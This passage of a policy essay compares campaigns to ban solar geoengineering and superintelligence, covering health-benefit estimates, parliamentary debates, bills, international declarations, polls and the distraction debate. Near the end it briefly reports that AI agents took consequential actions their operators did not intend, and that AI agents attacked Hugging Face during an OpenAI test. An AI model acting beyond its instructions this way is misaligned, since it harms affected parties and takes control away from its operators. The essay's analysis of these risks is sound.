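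Recent results in mathematics are evidence against relying on specialised programs. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, general-purpose models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold. In October 2026 Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers. Anthropic reports that an internal version of Claude, its general-purpose model, found the core algorithm with no human input. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most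 famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

By 2026, general models had overtaken specialised tools in mathematics, a field where a campaigner for such tools in 2024 might well have expected them to suffice. This is probably because training on programming, reading and long chains of reasoning also helps with proofs. If the same happens in biology, allowing only specialised programs would mean losing much of what AI could do for medicine.

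The proofs are weaker evidence against the campaigners' other claim, that nobody needs superintelligence. Alpöge worked with a model that does not outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and the superintelligence statement would allow people to keep using such a model. Deciding where to stop improving it is harder, since a company could reach superintelligence without intending to.

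Some people would therefore draw the line at autonomy. Moore objects specifically to "autonomous smarter-than-human machines", and ControlAI's draft counts a dangerous skill only if a system can exercise it independently. Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, founded in 2025, is trying to build a "Scientist AI" that would estimate the truth of statements without pursuing goals of its own. If that works, people could ask a very capable system how a disease spreads without giving it the means or the motive to act.

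This is a more promising line than specialisation, but users can cross it easily. A short program can prompt a model for the next step, carry it out, feed back the result and repeat. Companies sell agents because customers want the work done as well as explained, so the law would have to cover both the model and what people build around it.

A narrow system isn't necessarily safe either. A program that only designed better AI would count as specialised by most definitions, yet it is the kind of system that the Sanders-Casar bill and ControlAI's draft are intended above all to prevent. A regulator could probably maintain a list of plainly harmless specialised tools, but the list would not cover the general models that produce many of the benefits people now expect.

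### Fewer deaths from heat

Opponents of each ban argue that refusing the technology would also do harm. For solar geoengineering, the main harm would be to people in poor, hot countries, who would suffer heat that the technology would have prevented.

Harding, Vecchi and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Impact of solar geoengineering on temperature-attributable mortality* that, in a world 2.5°C warmer than before industrialisation, each 1°C of cooling from solar geoengineering would prevent more than 400,000 deaths a year. They used two climate models. In the main simulation, they doubled the carbon dioxide in the air and then dimmed the sun by 1.7%. They combined the resulting temperatures with records of how death rates change with heat and cold in 40 countries, and allowed for people growing richer and adapting by 2080.

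The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 1.2 million more deaths a year to 2.7 million fewer. Cooling would also cause some deaths from cold. Per degree of cooling, the yearly death rate would fall by 4 per 100,000 in Delhi and rise by 14 per 100,000 in Boston. On average, about 65% of the world's people would live where the death rate fell and 35% where it rose.

Harding and colleagues also compared the lives saved with deaths from air pollution and from skin cancer caused by ozone loss. On their central estimates, the lives saved were 13 times the deaths, but they put the chance that the lives saved would exceed the deaths at only 61%. They did not count drought, war or termination shock, and they call the comparison a first step. An earlier modelling study, *Climate econometric models indicate solar geoengineering would reduce inter-country income inequality*, found that cooling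 could speed up economic growth in hot developing countries, though the result depended on the economic model.

Biermann and colleagues reply that justice for the poor depends on political power as well as temperature. They agree that the poorest people would be among the first to suffer from drastic climate change. But those people would also have the least protection against a failed monsoon or another side effect, and their governments would probably have little say over the spraying. Biermann and colleagues do not think one injustice makes up for another, and they consider cutting emissions a feasible way to avoid both.

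Aarti Gupta, a co-author of the non-use article, and two colleagues argue that climate change is already "one planetary-scale experiment too many" (Kerry, Gupta and Hughes). The campaign goes further in its 2026 reply and rejects comparisons like Harding's as a reason to permit experiments. It interprets the precautionary principle to mean that the danger of warming is a reason to cut emissions but does not justify creating a second danger.

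That reply is strongest as a criticism of the simulation, because real governments would not dim the sun evenly, and they might stop halfway or go to war over it. But the refusal to compare risks is hard to accept. If emissions do not fall fast enough, a government that rules out cooling is also choosing who will be in danger, and people in Delhi could reasonably ask to see the estimates. A range that includes more than a million extra deaths a year is a good reason not to start spraying, but a weaker reason to stop research that could narrow the range.

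### Cures that arrive later

The corresponding loss for AI is slower progress in medicine and science. Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the boldest version of this argument, predicting that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, though nobody can test that yet. The mathematical proofs make rapid progress in pure reasoning more plausible, but a computer can check a proof within days, while a new drug has to go through years of human trials.

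The signers of the superintelligence statement disagree about how much a ban would give up. In Hardin's release, the actor Stephen Fry says that there is "simply no need" for superintelligence to get the most from AI, which implies that a ban would give up almost nothing. Bengio thinks advanced AI could "unlock solutions to major global challenges" but wants a safe design first, so for him a ban would delay something valuable.

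Bengio's position is easier to defend because it requires only a comparison of risks, not a guess about what a superintelligence could discover. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a superintelligence under human control would save 10 million lives a year, preventing about one in six deaths worldwide. A five-year delay would then lead to 50 million deaths that could have been prevented, equal to about 0.6% of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.6 percentage points.

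Dean Ball's estimate of the danger is low enough that he could consistently think a delay would do more harm than good, while Max Tegmark's is high enough to justify a delay of decades. Anyone who also counts future generations would think a much lower level of danger justified a delay. A ban that only handed the project to a more careless developer would be unjustified at any level of danger, because it would lose lives and increase the danger.

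### What people would have in the meantime

Delay has different consequences in the two cases. With solar geoengineering, the climate gets worse while governments wait. *Solar Radiation Management*, from the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), cites a UN forecast that warming will pass 1.5°C in the coming years and may peak between 2.2°C and 3.6°C this century. Governments can build sea walls and cut emissions during a ban, but solar geoengineering is the only known way to lower the global temperature within a year or two.

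Lifting a ban would not immediately restore the option of large-scale cooling. Iris Aero estimates that prototypes and preparation for mass production would take six years, and the fleet would still have to be built after that. A ban lifted in 2040 could therefore keep large-scale cooling out of reach until the late 2040s. That delay would matter much less if spraying before then would have been unwise anyway, and on present evidence it probably would have been.

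Neither the pause letter nor the MIRI draft would take existing models away, so most people would keep the benefits they already have. Doctors could still use the models to read scans, and mathematicians could still use them to look for proofs. Engineers would also find better uses for the same models, so some benefits would keep growing after training stopped.

The American bills offer less protection for beneficial uses. If the precursor list in the Sanders-Casar bill covers current models, patients and researchers could lose tools they already rely on. The data-centre bill would not restrict the models themselves, but demand for them could outgrow the computers that run them, which would raise prices or make users wait.

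## What the campaigns have changed, and the charge that they distract

Neither campaign has won the ban it asked for. Governments have not begun to negotiate a non-use agreement on solar geoengineering, and no country prohibits the development of superintelligence. But some politicians have taken up the campaigns' demands, and some governments have restricted the technologies for their own reasons.

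### How the appeals were supposed to work

The non-use campaign's website, Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, calls for a "strong political message" from governments, the United Nations and civil society. Gupta and colleagues explain that such a message could restrain people because a prohibition expresses a moral judgement, and in time states and ordinary people come to treat anyone who defies it as a deviant. The campaign therefore expects donors to avoid the field even where no law stops them.

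This method is slow. Gupta and colleagues trace the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons to a coalition of six states in June 1998, but 122 states didn't vote for a text until July 2017. No country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty. The solar campaign has an easier task because nobody owns a spraying fleet yet.

The superintelligence statement is instead meant, according to its preamble, to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

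Suppose 30 of the 100 members of a legislature privately oppose building superintelligence, but each will say so only if at least ten colleagues do too. If each believes that almost no one else agrees, all 30 keep quiet, which seems to confirm their belief. Telling each one privately that there are 30 might not help, because none would know whether the others had heard. A public list of names, with both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice on it, avoids this problem because each member can see that the others have seen it too.

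Critics doubted that agreement on such a vague demand was worth much. Dean Ball said that any working version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Max Tegmark replied that people had been right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", and Ball answered that a child labour ban was far easier to put into practice. Tegmark is right that a movement can start with a vague aim, but legislators who share that aim still need a text to vote on, and the definitions in the later bills have caused many problems.

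An appeal can also spread the wrong message. Mowshowitz, who collected that exchange, was pleased when the pause letter appeared in 2023, although he thought it too flawed to sign. He now thinks he was wrong to be pleased. He writes that opponents used the letter for years to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted to stop development immediately. He also thinks it weakened the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, published two months later and signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This is one commentator's judgement, but it helps to explain why the 2025 statement asked for nothing immediate.

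The bills of 2026 were supposed to turn these appeals into law, but they also work as appeals. A British private member's bill without government support has little chance of passing, but MPs often introduce one to draw attention to an issue, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) points out. Bernie Sanders saw a similar use for the American bill, telling Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now." A bill has an advantage over a petition because a government usually has to state whether it supports the bill.

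### The non-use campaign since 2022

Academic support for the non-use agreement is still growing, but more slowly than at first. The campaign started with 63 senior scholars in January 2022. By February 2024, Gupta and colleagues counted more than 490 academics and over 1,900 civil society organisations supporting it. The list of scholars has since passed 640. On those figures, about 17 scholars a month joined in the first two years, and fewer than five a month have joined since.

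The non-use campaign's main official support comes from Africa, whose environment ministers called for a global non-use mechanism in August 2023. That November, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution asking the European Commission and member states to start an international non-use agreement. In December 2024, the Commission's scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium on deployment but accepted that research could continue under strict conditions. Their position is closer to what Edward Parson and David Keith proposed in 2013 than to the campaign's five commitments.

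The African and European texts are the best evidence of the campaign's influence, because they use its vocabulary. Diplomats had discussed moratoriums on geoengineering since at least 2010, but hardly anyone spoke of "non-use" before 2022. The national and local bans have other origins. Mexico's ban came in January 2023, a year after the campaign began, but was a reaction to Make Sunsets.

The American bans are more awkward for the campaign. Tennessee banned the release of substances to alter the weather, temperature or intensity of sunlight in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana passed similar laws in 2025. These laws forbid outdoor experiments, as the second commitment would. But many of their supporters believe the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory that aircraft are already spraying the public with chemicals, and the non-use scholars do not. The campaign relies on its scholars' authority, so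 it gains little from allies who reject the science, and it may find it harder to persuade politicians who do not want to be associated with those allies.

Opposition to experiments also began before the campaign, since the Saami Council and its allies stopped the Harvard flight in 2021. In June 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, ended a University of Washington test that sprayed sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier. Local officials complained mainly that the researchers had not told them enough beforehand.

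Public funding has moved against the non-use campaign's aims. Britain's ARIA chose the first projects for its cooling programme in May 2025, more than three years after the campaign began, so the stigma has not deterred every funder. It may have discouraged others, but foundations that quietly decide against a grant leave no public record, so nobody can say how much money the campaign has kept out of the field.

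### After the pause letter

No general pause followed the letter of March 2023, but some of its smaller requests were met for a time. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government, and in November Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It is hard to credit the letter with either the order or the summit, because ChatGPT had come out four months before the letter and politicians were already worried.

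The effect of campaigning is easier to trace in the British Parliament. ControlAI started there at the end of 2024 with no contacts. Roughly sixteen months later, about three full-time staff had persuaded 125 parliamentarians to sign a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment of whether donors should give the group more money, also credits it with prompting two debates in the House of Lords.

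In a debate on 8 January 2026, a peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In another on 29 January, the Labour peer Philip Hunt asked what plans ministers had for an international moratorium, and thanked ControlAI for its support. Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, cited the superintelligence statement and the 800 prominent people behind it in the same debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The statement's organisers had hoped for this kind of effect.

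Hunt's most interesting precedent was Mary Warnock's committee on fertility treatment. In the 1980s it proposed banning experiments on human embryos older than 14 days, when scientists could keep one alive for only two days. Britain settled the limit before the technology reached it, and its embryo research did well afterwards. The example supports early legislation, but Warnock's limit was a number that any inspector could check, and a ban on superintelligence has no such number. Warnock's limit also left all the research of the day legal.

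About half of the ten speakers who preceded the minister wanted a moratorium or a prohibition. Pauline Neville-Jones, a former security minister, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term because Trump would block it. Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer who has worked on AI for decades, called a moratorium unenforceable. He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on regulating the models that will precede it.

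The Conservative peer Nick Markham argued against a unilateral moratorium, saying it would favour North Korea or al-Qaeda because superintelligence would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, which needs huge plants that other countries can see. His claim that it would be easier to hide is doubtful given the size of the data centres that train frontier models now, though better methods could make it more plausible.

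The minister, Liz Lloyd, offered no moratorium. She said that existing regulators would supervise most AI systems at the point of use, and that Britain would be safest if it was competitive in AI. A rule on use cannot do what the campaigners want. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones said that sector regulators could not control how people use a system more intelligent than the regulators are.

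### What happened to the Sobel bill

In March 2026 Alex Sobel and ControlAI had proposed a narrower measure, an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. The amendment, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres in an emergency. It also contained a definition of superintelligence, which would have been the first in any law. Over ten MPs from several parties supported the amendment.

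On 7 September the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament about several cases over the summer in which AI agents had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) said that OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute had all reported such incidents. Sobel introduced the bill to ban superintelligence the next day. The campaigners had already been working on the subject for more than a year, so the incidents were not the bill's origin, but they probably explain much of the attention it received.

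On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to assemble "a coalition of the willing" for an international agreement. Stan reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

The government had already refused, saying the bill was not the right approach. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that it was still exploring narrower measures against national security threats. Zac Goldsmith, who had signed the letter, asked in the Lords what ministers were discussing with other governments about superintelligence. The reply of 28 September, published in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), repeated the point-of-use policy and described cooperation on testing models, but did not mention a treaty.

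The bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists it twelfth of 28 private members' bills for that day. The Commons sits for only five hours on such Fridays and seldom gets through more than a few bills, so MPs almost certainly did not reach this one. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate planned for 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, which would be wrong if MPs had debated the Sobel bill six days earlier.

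The bill is also missing from UK Parliament's list for 4 December, another Friday set aside for private members' bills. Sobel may be able to find another date before the parliamentary session ends, but the bill lacks both time and government support, which Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* gives as the reasons such bills very rarely become law.

### The prospects of the Sanders-Casar bill

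The American bill has been no more successful so far. It faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), and it will lapse when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors can reintroduce it once Democrats hold both houses, but overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, and many Democrats have not endorsed a ban. Casar's narrower bill against recursive self-improvement looks more likely to get a vote.

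The sponsors found some supporters inside the industry. Fortune quotes a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks the most likely outcome of the present course is an existential catastrophe. Their support matters even though they are few, because it undermines the argument that only outsiders want a ban.

Possible presidential candidates also hurried to publish plans for AI that September. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI. Both acted after Sanders and Casar had announced their bill but before the text was released. The governors were probably responding to the same public worry as the bill's sponsors, and neither proposed banning superintelligence.

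### What governments chose instead

Officials have settled on human control and outside testing. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The following week, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

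France led a separate effort, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies had signed it, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that nations must draw a line in the sand. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) states the principle that humans always retain control over AI systems. Burnham wants the G20 to adopt this principle in a "Manchester Compact" next year.

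| Measure | Date | Who has agreed | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration at the UN | 21 September 2026 | 22 countries | AI must stay under human control |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | AI companies, with the US president | Voluntary commitments, including internal safety teams and outside auditors |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
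| Manchester Compact | Proposed 30 November 2026 | Nobody yet | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, beneficial use |

None of these measures prohibits developing any technology. Read literally, the principle of human control would rule out a superintelligence that nobody could control, which is most of what the campaigners want. But it leaves open who decides whether a system is controllable, so a company that believes its control methods work could sign the principle and continue development. The auditors in the White House accord could matter more than the grander declarations if they get real access and publish what they find.

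Burnham is now planning an initiative at the G20, as the 70 lawmakers had asked, but his change of tone had more immediate causes. The day before he spoke, the AI Security Institute wrote to him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. The MP Liam Byrne, who questioned him the day he spoke, says in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that a committee report published two weeks earlier had set out many of the principles Burnham adopted. The campaigners can fairly claim to have made the subject familiar to MPs, but Burnham did not adopt their remedy.

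The Future of Life Institute's demands have become more specific. In response to the UN meeting, its president, Anthony Aguirre, asked every country to require licensing before development and release, hold companies and their executives liable, halt the most dangerous capabilities (he singled out recursive self-improvement), and exclude companies that break basic safety rules. These demands would be easier to write into law than the one-sentence statement, and a halt to self-improvement might achieve much of the statement's purpose.

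### What the polls asked

Campaigners in both fields say that the public agrees with them, but poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded. On 3 April 2023 the polling company YouGov told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of profound risks to society. It then asked whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", and 69% said yes. Later that month the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults a differently worded question about a pause, and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Both polls found more support than opposition, but the 18-point gap in support within a few weeks suggests that many people had no settled view.

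The Future of Life Institute's poll for the superintelligence statement surveyed about 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its figure of 64% counts both people who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and people who thought nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo. The interviews ended more than two weeks before the institute released its statement, so the statement cannot have produced these opinions. The poll measured agreement with a principle, and people who agree with it might not accept a particular law, such as one that took away a product they use.

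Public opinion on solar geoengineering is less favorable to the campaign. In 2022, Chad Baum and colleagues surveyed more than 30,000 people in 30 countries about a range of climate technologies, including stratospheric aerosol injection. The results, published in *Nature Communications* in 2024, showed more support in poorer countries than in rich ones. Most people know very little about the technology, so these are first impressions, and the survey did not ask about a non-use agreement. Still, the results make it harder to assume that people in the countries most exposed to warming want the technology banned.

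### Whether geoengineering distracts from cutting emissions

Supporters of the non-use agreement say that research on solar geoengineering distracts governments from cutting emissions. In the AI debate, critics make the charge of distraction against the campaigners, saying that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing.

The Saami Council called the climate version "moral hazard", and several researchers have tested it on members of the public. Christine Merk, Gert Pönitzsch and Katrin Rehdanz published the first such experiment in 2016, with more than 650 participants in Germany. They told some participants about aerosol injection, then gave everyone a chance to spend money on offsetting carbon emissions. Those told about it spent more. The researchers think aerosol injection frightened these participants and that they wanted to make it unnecessary.

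How geoengineering is presented seems to matter, though. Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues reported in 2019 that Americans became less supportive of cutting emissions after reading about geoengineering as a major solution to climate change. Presenting it as a small part of the answer seemed to avoid this. The finding gives the campaign some support, since companies and enthusiastic politicians are likely to present geoengineering as a major solution.

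Talbot Andrews, Andrew Delton and Reuben Kline (2022) ran economic games in which a group had to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player, the policymaker, decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others, the citizens, decided how much to pay towards cutting emissions. The citizens kept paying even when the policymaker used geoengineering. But the policymakers expected them to stop, so they often declined to use it, which left everyone worse off.

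So the charge looks weak when it concerns ordinary people. The non-use campaign is more worried about governments and fossil fuel companies, and experiments with volunteers cannot show how an oil-producing state would behave if a cheap cooling programme were available. Such a government might understand the science and still use the programme as an excuse to delay cutting emissions. The fear is reasonable, but it is still a prediction, because no government has yet had the option.

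### Whether superintelligence distracts from present harm

The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected within days that the letter dwelt on an imagined future and ignored what companies were already doing. They named the exploitation of workers, the use of people's data without permission, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose when content was synthetic and to document their training data and models.

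Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a similar complaint the same week and have since developed it into a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to spread through the economy over decades because institutions change slowly. They argue that trying to prevent superintelligence by restricting who can build powerful AI would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. They would rather make society resilient, for example by improving defences against cyberattacks.

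This is a stronger objection than the charge of distraction, because it would still apply if governments had unlimited time. Resilience is worth having whatever happens. But the objection assumes that defenders will have time to adapt, and the campaigners' main fear is a system that improves too fast for that. Later events have also weakened the view that loss of control is a distant worry. In a statement to Parliament, Narayan described agents that had already gone beyond their instructions, and Aguirre mentions an attack by AI agents on the software company Hugging Face during a test run by OpenAI. Such incidents cause harm now and are a warning about more capable systems.

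The campaigners' other reply is that people can worry about two things at once. The pause letter also asked for liability rules, outside audits and watermarks on synthetic media, which were close to some of what its critics wanted. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the reply in three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. They showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more.

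As in the climate experiments, the participants were members of the public reading for a few minutes. Legislators are less able to deal with two subjects at once, because their hours and officials are limited. In the Lords debate of 29 January, Wilf Stevenson, a Labour peer, said that Ofcom, which regulates online services in Britain, already had enough to do and had yet to meet expectations under the Online Safety Act. A regulator in that position might have to neglect one task to take on another, though Stevenson was not accusing the campaigners of distraction.

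There is little sign that concern about superintelligence has crowded out other concerns in Britain. Clement-Jones complained in the same debate that the government had promised binding AI regulation in July 2024 and had since produced neither a consultation nor a draft. If superintelligence had become the priority, one would expect ministers to have acted on it. Instead, they had defended regulating AI at the point of use, which at least in principle is aimed at the harms the critics care about.
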